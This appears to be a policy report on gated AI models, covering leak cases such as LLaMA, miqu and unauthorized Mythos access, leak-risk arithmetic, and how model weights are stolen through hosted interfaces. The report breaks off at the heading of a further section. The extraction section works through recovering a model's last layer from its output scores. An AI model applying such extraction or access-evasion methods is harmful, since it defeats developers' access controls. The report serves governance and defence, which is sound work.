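# How gated AI models leak or are copied, and what contracts and legal threats do to prevent it

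## What gating is and what it leaves in the recipient's hands

A gated AI model is one that its developer gives only to recipients that it has approved and that have accepted its conditions. Gating is a middle course between publishing a model and keeping it in-house. Developers use it, for example, for models that predict the structure of biological molecules and for models so good at finding security flaws that it matters who has them. The recipient may be a single researcher, a bank or a government team, and the developer always depends on that recipient to keep the model from spreading further.

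### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which turn an input (a question, say, or a protein sequence) into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers that go into that arithmetic alongside the input. During training, a computer runs the model on enormous quantities of data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. The weights therefore hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats access to them as the central question in governing open models. Someone who has the weights and the code that lays out the calculations can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

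Weights are ordinary data, however expensive they are to produce. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each or 810 at two. Either version fits on a portable drive. Running a model that size is harder than copying it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at eight Nvidia H100 chips costing roughly $25,000 each, or about $200,000 before servers. But cloud companies rent out such chips, and small models run on a personal computer.

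A copy of the model runs without the developer's involvement, so it still works if the developer deletes the original or changes its terms. Its holder can make another copy in the time it takes to transfer the data. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights, which anyone may download, come with "no undo button", and the same is true of a file sent to one approved recipient. The holder can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it a little further on new data, which is a cheap way to remove its safeguards.

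### Why developers gate at all

Withholding a model has drawbacks, even if it might seem the safest course when nobody can recall a released one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a 2026 paper on giving different users different capabilities, describes the choice developers otherwise face as all or nothing: deploy a model that has both good and harmful uses and accept the misuse, or withhold it and lose the benefits.

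Computer security is the clearest case. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to the criminals who exploit them as to the engineers who repair them, so a developer may want the engineers to have it first. Developers disagree about how widely to grant access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use its Claude Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to reach many more defenders and offering stronger capabilities to those who passed stricter identity checks. In biology, the worry is that a design tool could help someone engineer a dangerous pathogen. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends gating partly because it makes such misuse less likely and partly because it provides a basis for overseeing how people use the tool.

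Developers may also gate a model for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind at first offered AlphaFold 3, its model of molecular structure, only through a website. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* attributes this in part to the company's commercial ambitions for Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. Scientists complained that they could not reproduce the results without the code and weights, and Google DeepMind then published the code and let academics apply for the weights. One reason to offer gated downloads, rather than only access through a website, is that some research, such as the study of a model's internal workings, often requires the weights themselves. Organisations with sensitive data may also prefer to run a model on their own machines.

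### How a gate works, step by step

Two programmes running in late 2026 show the steps, one for each kind of delivery. Researchers at universities and other non-commercial bodies use a request form to ask for a copy of the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*. Security professionals apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* to use Claude models with fewer of the blocks that normally stop hacking-related work. The Claude models stay on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners.

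Gating starts with an application. A researcher who wants AlphaFold 3 gives a name, work email address, country and institution. Anthropic takes one application per organisation, from an administrator, though individuals may apply for the lowest of its three tiers.

The developer then checks that the applicant is real. Google asks for the institution's website or, failing that, another public page that confirms it exists, such as a LinkedIn profile. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. It also asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number.

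Google and Anthropic differ most in how much effort they put into vetting an applicant's purpose. Google restricts the weights to non-commercial use and aims to respond within two or three business days. Anthropic asks every applicant to describe the security work they want access for, and requires more evidence for higher tiers. A firm that attacks its clients' systems with their permission to find weaknesses must show evidence such as an industry accreditation or recent credit for a published vulnerability. Applicants who want to test power grids or interbank payment systems go through a longer review that Anthropic conducts with the US government. For biological models, *Know Your Scientist* (2026) instead proposes that research institutions vouch for their own staff and take responsibility for the vetting.

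Next, the applicant accepts an agreement. Both developers forbid recipients from passing the model to outsiders, but the detailed terms differ a good deal.

From delivery onward, the two programmes have little in common. Google gives the approved researcher's account permission to download the weights, and it puts an identifier specific to that request in each file. At a shared computing centre, each user may need a separate copy. According to Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* page, the university supplies the software and reference data but not the weights, so every user must obtain a personal copy from Google and place it on the university's machines. Anthropic sends no weights. Instead, an administrator at the recipient organisation switches on access for chosen staff, up to 75 people in the middle tier and 25 in the highest.

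What a developer can monitor depends on how it delivers the model. Anthropic keeps data on how recipients use its models so that it can look for misuse, though it exempts some organisations. Google keeps the request form and a record of the download, but it cannot see what the researcher does with the file afterwards.

The last step is revocation. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a recipient whose access is withdrawn no longer has the model. Google can refuse a second download, but the researcher still has the first one on disk.

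Some gates are much weaker than either of these. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lets anyone who uploads a model put it behind a request form. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that approval is automatic by default, so a user who shares a username and email address gets the files at once. Uploaders can switch to manual approval and can block a user at any time, but a block doesn't affect files the user has already saved.

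### Who gets in, and what they get

Releasing a model involves two decisions, which people often merge when they describe gating as a point on a line from closed to open. The developer decides who gets access, approved recipients or the public, and what kind of access they get. Downloadable access gives them a copy of the weights, while hosted access lets them send queries to a model that the developer or its provider runs. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) similarly separates which groups receive access, which parts of the model they may reach and what they may do with those parts. AlphaFold 3 is available in both forms. Its weights are gated, while its website offers hosted access to non-commercial users generally, for a narrower range of molecules.

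*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) presents the best-known map of these options, a gradient based on five years of AI releases. It has six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through an API (an interface that lets other software send queries), downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman treats "gated or public" as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable release. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) redrew the gradient with gated downloads as a level between API access and downloads for all. This version is easier to read, but it doesn't show that a developer can gate a hosted model too.

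Solaiman calls gated downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things with colleagues in the same circles, and the developer cannot fully see whether a recipient is sharing a screen, lending a password or sending the weights to somebody else. Later the same month, Meta began to take requests for its language model LLaMA, and about a week afterwards the weights were online. Solaiman still sees some value in gating, because it puts barriers in the way of sharing. Both points seem right. Gating lets the developer choose how many people hold a copy and who they are, which affects how likely a leak is, but it cannot stop a recipient from sending the file to someone else.

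Shevlane (2022) had already argued for hosting on these grounds in *Structured Access*. The paper describes a model as both information, in the form of files that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that does work. Publishing the files gives away both, while hosting lets people use the tool without the information they would need to recreate it. The developer can then set rules on use, watch for breaches, cap the number of queries and change its mind later.

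Shevlane thinks a developer could not get the same result by sharing only some of the information, and gives the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. This could not limit people to good uses, because users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot and those who could not replace the code had nothing that worked. Technical locks on downloaded copies exist, including licence keys that expire and weights that perform well only with a secret key. Shevlane regards them as weaker than control over a server and calls structured access to local copies "an uphill struggle".

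One objection to hosting is that it leaves the developer in charge of everyone's access. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets users control only their own use of it, so sharing power would require governments or independent bodies to set the access rules. A university laboratory may also be unable to afford a secure service for outsiders, and Shevlane suggests a central platform that would host models for many developers. Research that needs the weights is the hardest to support through hosting. A scientist could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it and return the results, but that suits some studies better than others. Where it does not suit, the developer has to either trust the recipient with a copy of the weights or do without the research.

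*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, an October 2026 proposal, recommends either gated downloads or hosted access for fairly capable models. It says such controls are meant to ensure that someone identifiable answers for the use, that a record of the use exists, and that somebody can step in if misuse occurs. Hosted access can serve all three purposes. After a gated download, the developer still has the recipient's name, but it has no record of use unless the recipient keeps one, and it cannot shut the model off.

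### The routes of escape

Hosting removes the simplest way for a recipient to leak a model, but the recipient still has a login and the model's answers, which both have some value to an outsider. The table also includes a route that doesn't require a recipient.

| Route | What it requires | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on weights | A recipient with downloadable access, and an outsider with hardware to run the model | Try to trace the copy, ask websites to take it down, go to court. It cannot switch the copy off |
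| Passing on access | A recipient with hosted access who lends a password or key, shares a screen or relays queries | Block the account, replace the keys, search the logs. Answers already given stay with the outsider |
| Parameter extraction: working out some of a hidden model's weights or dimensions from its outputs | Hosted access, well-chosen queries and often numerical detail in the answers | Limit queries and withhold the detail in future. It cannot take back what the outsider has worked out |
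| Distillation: training another model on the first one's answers | Many answers, computing power and skill in training models | Cut off further answers, go to court. The substitute runs without the developer |
| Rebuilding from published descriptions | A paper or released code, plus data, computing power and skill; no access to the model | Publish less next time |

What the outsider gets depends on the route. Passing on weights gives them the whole model permanently, while a borrowed login gives access to it only until the developer notices. Parameter extraction has revealed some details of gated models. Solaiman reports that people used a testing tool from EleutherAI, an open research group, to determine the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API, though a model's size reveals far less than its weights would. Distillation and rebuilding give the outsider a new model, which may be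 worse than the original.

Gating does least to prevent rebuilding, because however carefully a developer vets recipients, a competitor may get much of what it needs from the developer's own publications, such as the paper announcing the model. Brammer notes that technical papers can contain the training process, code and configuration settings, and that even a paper without them can show others that a capability is possible and worth attempting.

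## How recipients leak weights and access

Good public evidence exists for four leaks of gated AI models between August 2022 and April 2026. In the first three, somebody posted the weights online, and in the fourth, a group of outsiders used a hosted model without approval. Other leaks have probably gone unreported, since a recipient who quietly gives a colleague a copy leaves no public trace.

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

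The startup Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, in stages. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, more than 10,000 testers were already creating 1.7 million images a day when it began offering the weights to researchers, with a public release to follow soon. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew report in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat* that applicants gave an email address and a reason for wanting the model.

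Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began, by Solaiman's count, and a few days before a release planned for 22 August. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August and places the leak on 4chan, an anonymous message board, where users made fake pornographic images of celebrities. The model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good gaming PC could run it.

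Mind Matters (2022) reports that Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to safeguards such as the software package's filter, which is meant to block offensive images. Anyone who has the files can switch that filter off. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and there is no sign that Stability AI sued anyone. The company had little to gain from suing, because it was about to release the same files publicly.

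### LLaMA, February and March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta invited academics, industrial research laboratories and people in government and civil society to apply for the weights of LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights each. It announced no plan to release them publicly. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta intended to judge applications case by case and that its licence allowed only non-commercial use, with a focus on research.

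Meta's application process kept access to LLaMA restricted for about a week. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that a download link appeared on 4chan on a Friday and quickly spread. The link was a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from others who have it and share those pieces in turn, without a central copy that could be deleted. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* adds that someone then proposed putting the link on Meta's own LLaMA page on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to mock the application process.

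Meta asked websites to remove copies. In its notice about one GitHub page, it alleged "unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties" and copyright infringement, though the copyright claim depends on whether copyright covers weights. The page went offline, and the chief executive of Hugging Face warned users not to upload the weights. These steps did not affect the copies that people had already downloaded and were sharing by torrent.

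Meta's objections may have had more influence on people with reputations to protect. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Stanford researchers who had built Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. Anonymous 4chan users had no reason to wait for such a discussion. The article also predicts that bad actors will use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obey the rules. If so, the licence mainly restrains the people Meta was least worried about.

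Meta did not deny the leak. It said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still struck the right balance. Fortune (2023) reports that Meta did not intend to stop sharing models with researchers. Meta does not appear to have publicly named the recipient responsible or sued anyone over the leak.

The strongest official reaction came from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the US Senate (2023), who wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 6 June. They called the model's appearance online regrettable and argued that Meta should have known it would spread, given how few protections the release had. They also hinted that Meta might not mind much, noting that it called the release a leak while its chief AI scientist described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

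The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what it had done to stop them from sharing the weights. They also asked whether it had considered hosting the model instead. VentureBeat reports that Zuckerberg would not discuss the letter beyond restating that Meta believed in doing AI research openly. Meta does not seem to have published the number of recipients at the time of the leak, which would help a good deal in estimating how reliable each of them was.

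### Mistral's "miqu", January 2024

Many people applied for access to LLaMA, but a leak can also come from a few business customers. On or about 28 January 2024, an account called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and an anonymous 4chan user linked to it the same day. VentureBeat reports that people soon suspected the model came from Mistral, a French AI company, because it expected prompts in Mistral's format. The model also came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised", meaning that the model's weights were stored less precisely so that it could run on cheaper hardware.

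Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the suspicion within days. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the copy carried a watermark. He named neither the employee nor the customer, and did not say whether the watermark had helped Mistral identify them. According to Mensch, Mistral had made the model for a few selected customers by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023. The model therefore leaked about four months, at most, after that training ended.

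On the leaked model's page, Mensch suggested that the poster "might consider attribution", but he did not ask for the files to be removed. In the discussion there, Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, one user asked Mensch to release the whole model now that it was out. Another replied that the model was stolen and that a company in Mistral's position would normally demand its removal and possibly sue. A third pointed out that people had already converted the files back to a more precise format suitable for further training.

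There is no public record of a lawsuit, although Mistral may have settled the matter privately with its customer. Mensch called miqu an old model that the company had "distributed quite openly", and hinted that better ones were coming. A developer that felt it had more to lose might have acted differently, so miqu is weak evidence of what would happen to someone who leaked a company's best model.

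### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic had much stronger reasons to keep control of Claude Mythos Preview. In tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers and written working programs to exploit them. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model and Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations hosted access so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and about 40 other organisations.

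A handful of outsiders were using the model the same day. They belonged to a private group on the chat service Discord that collected information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group gained access by combining that person's position with knowledge of Anthropic's usual practices. Hackers had earlier taken some of that knowledge from Mercor, another company in the AI industry. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) describes the techniques as ordinary and well known.

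The public learned of this two weeks later, on 21 April, from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named "for fear of reprisal". The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. It had used Mythos regularly throughout those two weeks and reportedly still had access when the story came out, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

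Anthropic has not said whether it knew about the group before Bloomberg approached the company. If it did, it had not shut the group out. The members said they were curious and had no wish to attack anyone. According to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, they used the model to build simple websites. This may have made them harder to spot, because a system that looks for hacking would be unlikely to flag someone making a web page. One member claimed that the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

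Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access went beyond that vendor's environment or affected its own core systems. Jungco notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that the investigation was still open, its full scope was unclear and nobody had publicly identified the vendor. As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published a final account, and no lawsuit or prosecution is publicly known. Anthropic may have dismissed someone or ended a contract without announcing it.

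The failure seems to have been on Anthropic's side rather than the recipients'. The person involved worked for one of Anthropic's suppliers, and no account blames the companies that Anthropic had vetted and admitted to Glasswing. The Next Web calls the incident as much a failure of the vendor's security as of Anthropic's control over the model. Better vetting of recipients or a stricter agreement with them would not have prevented it. Anthropic would have needed to hold its contractors to the same standard as recipients.

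David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That number is plausible and matters a great deal, as the arithmetic below shows. Lindner also inferred that China must already have broken in, since a random online group had managed it. This is a guess, because the group had help from an insider and its success doesn't show that anyone else had the same help.

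### Shutting off a login and recalling a file

The outsiders who used Mythos never had the weights, so once Anthropic cut off their access, they would have only the websites they had built and the answers they had saved. But people who downloaded the LLaMA weights in March 2023 can still run the model today.

In June 2026, Anthropic showed how quickly a developer can withdraw hosted models. According to a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), a US government directive reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, as Kahn (2026) also reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. This cut off many customers whom the directive did not cover. But a developer that had sent out the weights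 could only have asked recipients to delete their files.

People who want models to stay available have become better organised since LLaMA. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises an archive of openly released models that nobody can take down, with checksums that let downloaders confirm a file is intact. The same method would work for a leaked file. A takedown request can still make a model harder for casual users to find, which may help in the first days after a leak.

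A developer can revoke access only if it knows whom to cut off. Anthropic could have ended the Discord group's access on the first day, but the group still had it after two weeks. A developer that hosts its model can limit how long a leak lasts, but how well it does so depends on its monitoring.

### LLaMA compared with OPT-175B

Not every gated model leaks. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and studied the risks with outside partners in the meantime. The larger versions are not known to have leaked before OpenAI published them. OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, is an even closer comparison with LLaMA. Meta offered it to researchers in May 2022, nine months before LLaMA, and it is not known to have leaked publicly either.

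Meta gated OPT-175B and LLaMA in almost the same way. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced a non-commercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and invited applications from academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Meta reused much of that wording for LLaMA. In both cases, successful applicants downloaded the weights. Because the terms were so similar, they are unlikely to explain why LLaMA leaked within a week and OPT-175B apparently never did.

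OPT-175B was also in demand and widely distributed. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) reports more than 4,500 requests by late July 2022. By then Meta had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories, and any of them could have posted the files on 4chan.

One difference is how hard the models are to run. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up 350 gigabytes, and Meta ran it on 16 of Nvidia's V100 data-centre chips. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA takes up 26 gigabytes at the same precision. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the programmer Simon Willison ran that version on a MacBook, and that another user ran the largest LLaMA on a single data-centre chip. Stable Diffusion and the quantised miqu also suited modest hardware. A hobbyist could do very little with a leaked copy of OPT-175B, so people had less reason to leak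 it or pass it on.

Demand for OPT and LLaMA also differed, especially outside universities. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) presented OPT as a way for researchers to study large models that they could otherwise use only through a company's interface. LLaMA was smaller and better, and beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on the tests that Meta reported. It also came out three months after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Meta had let anyone download the smaller OPT models, at first those with up to 30 billion weights, so people who wanted to experiment at home could use those. Meta gated even the smallest version of LLaMA, so they had to qualify as researchers or find a leaked copy.

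Meta may also have vetted applicants for the two models differently. For OPT-175B, it checked each request by hand and gave priority to applicants with previous publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. Published researchers are easy to find and could damage their careers by leaking a model. Meta described its decisions on LLaMA as case by case, but without its answers to the senators, it is hard to know whether it checked applicants as carefully. If it was less careful, vetting would explain some of the difference between the two outcomes.

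Demand and ease of use probably mattered more than the wording of the terms. We cannot conclude from the comparison that the terms had no effect, because both models were released with them. They may have deterred many of the 668 OPT recipients and most of the LLaMA recipients, but it would have taken only one undeterred person to leak LLaMA.

### How the risk grows with the number of recipients

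Some simple arithmetic shows why one person matters so much. Let p be the chance that any one recipient leaks the model while the gate is in place, and n the number of recipients. Each recipient keeps the model secure with probability 1 − p. If they behave independently, the chance that all of them do is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

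1 − (1 − p)^n

The table gives results for a recipient with a one in a thousand chance of leaking and for one with half that chance. Both probabilities are illustrative.

| Number of recipients (n) | Chance of at least one leak if p = 0.1% | Chance of at least one leak if p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 2% |
| 668 | 49% | 28% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

For a small group, halving p, each recipient's chance of leaking, roughly halves the risk of a leak. With 10,000 recipients it makes almost no difference, since a leak is nearly certain either way. Keeping the risk below 5% at that size would require each recipient's chance of leaking to be about one in 195,000. If a stern contract did make every recipient half as likely to leak, it would reduce the risk about as much as admitting half as many recipients under the old contract. A developer that relied on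 the contract to justify doubling its list would therefore face about the same risk as before.

The row for 668 recipients applies to OPT-175B. If each approved entity had a 0.1% chance of leaking, there was a 51% chance that none would. The absence of a known leak could therefore be luck, which makes the comparison with LLaMA weaker than it first looks. The absence is still evidence against much higher rates, because at 0.45% per entity Meta would have had only about a 5% chance of avoiding a leak.

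By the same reasoning, the miqu leak should make us doubt that a company's chance of leaking a model is as low as 0.1%. Mistral had given the model to a few customers, and even with ten customers at 0.1% each, the chance of a leak is only about 1%. Either Mistral was very unlucky or its customers were riskier than that. But we know about miqu only because it leaked. Many developers have probably shared early models with a few customers without a leak, and those cases don't get reported.

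The estimated risk also depends heavily on whether a developer counts organisations or people as recipients. Project Glasswing had roughly 50 organisations. If each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the model, the overall risk of a leak would be 5%. But if 60 people at each organisation could use the model, and each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking it, there would be 3,000 possible leakers and a 95% risk. Each organisation would then have a nearly 6% chance of leaking, not 0.1%. A developer that thinks of its list as 50 trusted partners can easily underestimate the risk in this way. It should also count its own contractors, who are not on the list of recipients.

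The formula assumes that recipients leak independently, but in practice they don't. If 1,000 laboratories all kept the model on one shared computing platform, and the only risk were a 0.1% chance of someone breaking into it, each laboratory's copy would still have a 0.1% chance of leaking. But all the copies would leak together, so the chance of at least one leak would be 0.1% rather than 63%.

Demand links recipients in a similar way. A developer may not know in advance whether its model will become popular. If p is equally likely to be zero, because nobody outside wants the model, or 0.2%, because many people do, its average is still 0.1%. But with 1,000 recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 43%, compared with 63% if p were certain to be 0.1%. When recipients tend to leak in the same circumstances, the formula overstates the risk of at least one leak.

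Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. One careless recipient with a 20% chance of leaking adds as much risk as about 220 recipients at 0.1%, so finding and refusing that applicant would do more good than slightly improving everybody else. If a developer starts with the applicants it trusts most, p will probably rise as the list grows, and the risk will then climb faster than in the table.

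When recipients download the weights, the right measure is the chance of at least one leak, because one copy on a torrent is enough to make the model public. With hosted access, a developer can tolerate several leaks if it closes each one quickly, so it needs to know how many to expect and how long each will last. The expected number is the number of recipients (n) multiplied by the chance that each one leaks (p), so 1,000 recipients at 0.1% would produce one leak on average.

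## Reverse engineering hidden parameters

A recipient with hosted access never receives the weights, but every answer it gets is computed using them. Researchers have used such answers to recover one layer of several commercial language models and to roughly estimate the models' size. A recipient may also hold a protected copy of the weights, in a phone app or on a server in its own building, and can then try to break the protection instead.

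### How scores reveal the last layer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, from the text so far. It then multiplies this vector by its last layer, a matrix of weights, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to produce it next.

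The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In Meta's first LLaMA models, the vector had between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the list had 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this difference in length to extract the first precise information about the weights of commercial language models.

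A toy model shows how. Its vocabulary has four tokens and its hidden vector has two numbers, a and b. The last layer, W, is a secret matrix of eight weights:

| | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Token 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 2 | −1 |

The four scores are therefore a, b, a + b and 2a − b. An outsider sends three prompts, for which the model happens to compute the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The outsider sees only the scores:

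| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Token 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The third column is the second minus the first. Every column the outsider adds with a new prompt will also be a combination of the first two, because the model builds each column from only two hidden numbers. The outsider can therefore conclude that the hidden vector has length two. The rank of the table (its number of independent columns) equals the hidden dimension.

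The first two columns also contain the last layer in disguise. They form a matrix M that equals W multiplied by G, where G holds the first two hidden vectors side by side:

G = [1 3; 2 1]

The outsider knows M but cannot separate it into W and G. A model with M as its last layer and (1, 0) as its hidden vector would give the same scores for the first prompt as the real model does with W and (1, 2). The two models would answer every prompt identically, so the outsider can recover the last layer only "up to a linear transformation". This leaves less uncertainty in a large model than in this example. With a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256, G has about 6% as many numbers as W.

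Computers round their results, so in practice the columns never combine exactly. Carlini and colleagues dealt with this using singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes to a table. The contributions drop sharply once the number of directions counted passes the hidden dimension. They tested the method on six open models whose dimensions were already public, and it came within one of the correct figure for five of them. The exception was GPT-2 Small, for which it gave 757 instead of 768, apparently because that model makes effective use of only 757 dimensions.

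### What it cost, and what providers changed

No commercial service showed its users the full list of scores. But OpenAI's interface gave the probabilities of the top five tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to reconstruct the missing scores. They tested five models with OpenAI's permission:

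| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and helped check the recovered layers of ada and babbage, which were almost identical to the real ones once the researchers had allowed for the unknown G. The team then deleted the data and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models. But another group had independently found the same weakness, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) cites the upper limit of 4,650 that this group published for gpt-3.5-turbo's dimension.

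OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A provider can remove logit bias, refuse to combine it with probabilities, or add noise to the scores. Each option makes the interface less useful to legitimate users, some of whom rely on logit bias to keep a model's output in a required format. Most commercial providers have nevertheless stopped offering logit bias and show at most the probability of the token the model produced, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major provider still giving any access to probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

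### Why the method stops at one layer

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, it has about 1.05 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5%. It is also not useful by itself, because it only converts the hidden vectors produced by the other layers into scores.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that an outsider who has enough probabilities can work out the hidden vector for any prompt, again up to a linear transformation. This reveals the lower layers' output but not how they computed it. The toy example worked because the last step consists only of multiplication and addition. Lower layers also contain non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, so their outputs do not combine as simply. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious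 way around this.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that a better technique would not remove the obstacle, because many different sets of weights give exactly the same outputs. In one small artificial network, the inputs used only 8 of 64 available directions, so 87.5% of the information in one layer's weights had no effect on any output, and no number of queries could reveal it.

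This should give a developer little reassurance, because a thief doesn't need weights that never affect an answer, and a different set of weights that behaved identically would be just as useful. The difficulty of working out the weights of dozens of non-linear layers from the outside is better protection, but it is a practical obstacle that could shrink as methods improve.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) recovered a whole transformer block, the unit that language models stack, in the laboratory. The largest block had just over a million weights, and the extraction needed fewer queries than there were weights. All 72 attempts succeeded. Even when the target used low-precision arithmetic, the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1%.

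The December 2026 result advances the mathematics, but it does not give a recipient a way to extract a commercial model. Zheng and colleagues could feed any numbers directly into the block and read its numerical output, whereas a user of a hosted model sends text, which passes through every block in turn, and usually gets only text back. The blocks were also synthetic, with random rather than trained weights. Even for simpler networks, exact recovery is much harder when only the final choice is visible. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that the difficulty can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

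An attacker can't feasibly remove even about half of the remaining uncertainty about a large model's last layer. Before that layer, a model rescales its hidden vector to a nearly fixed length, which places the scores on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse. Knowing the ellipse's shape would reveal the layer up to a rotation. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that enough queries to find it would cost, at September 2025 prices, about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and $16 million for a 70-billion-weight model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. Queries have since become cheaper, but the time needed to calculate the shape from the results grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, and they extrapolate that the calculation would take thousands of years for the largest of these models.

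### What restricted interfaces still give away

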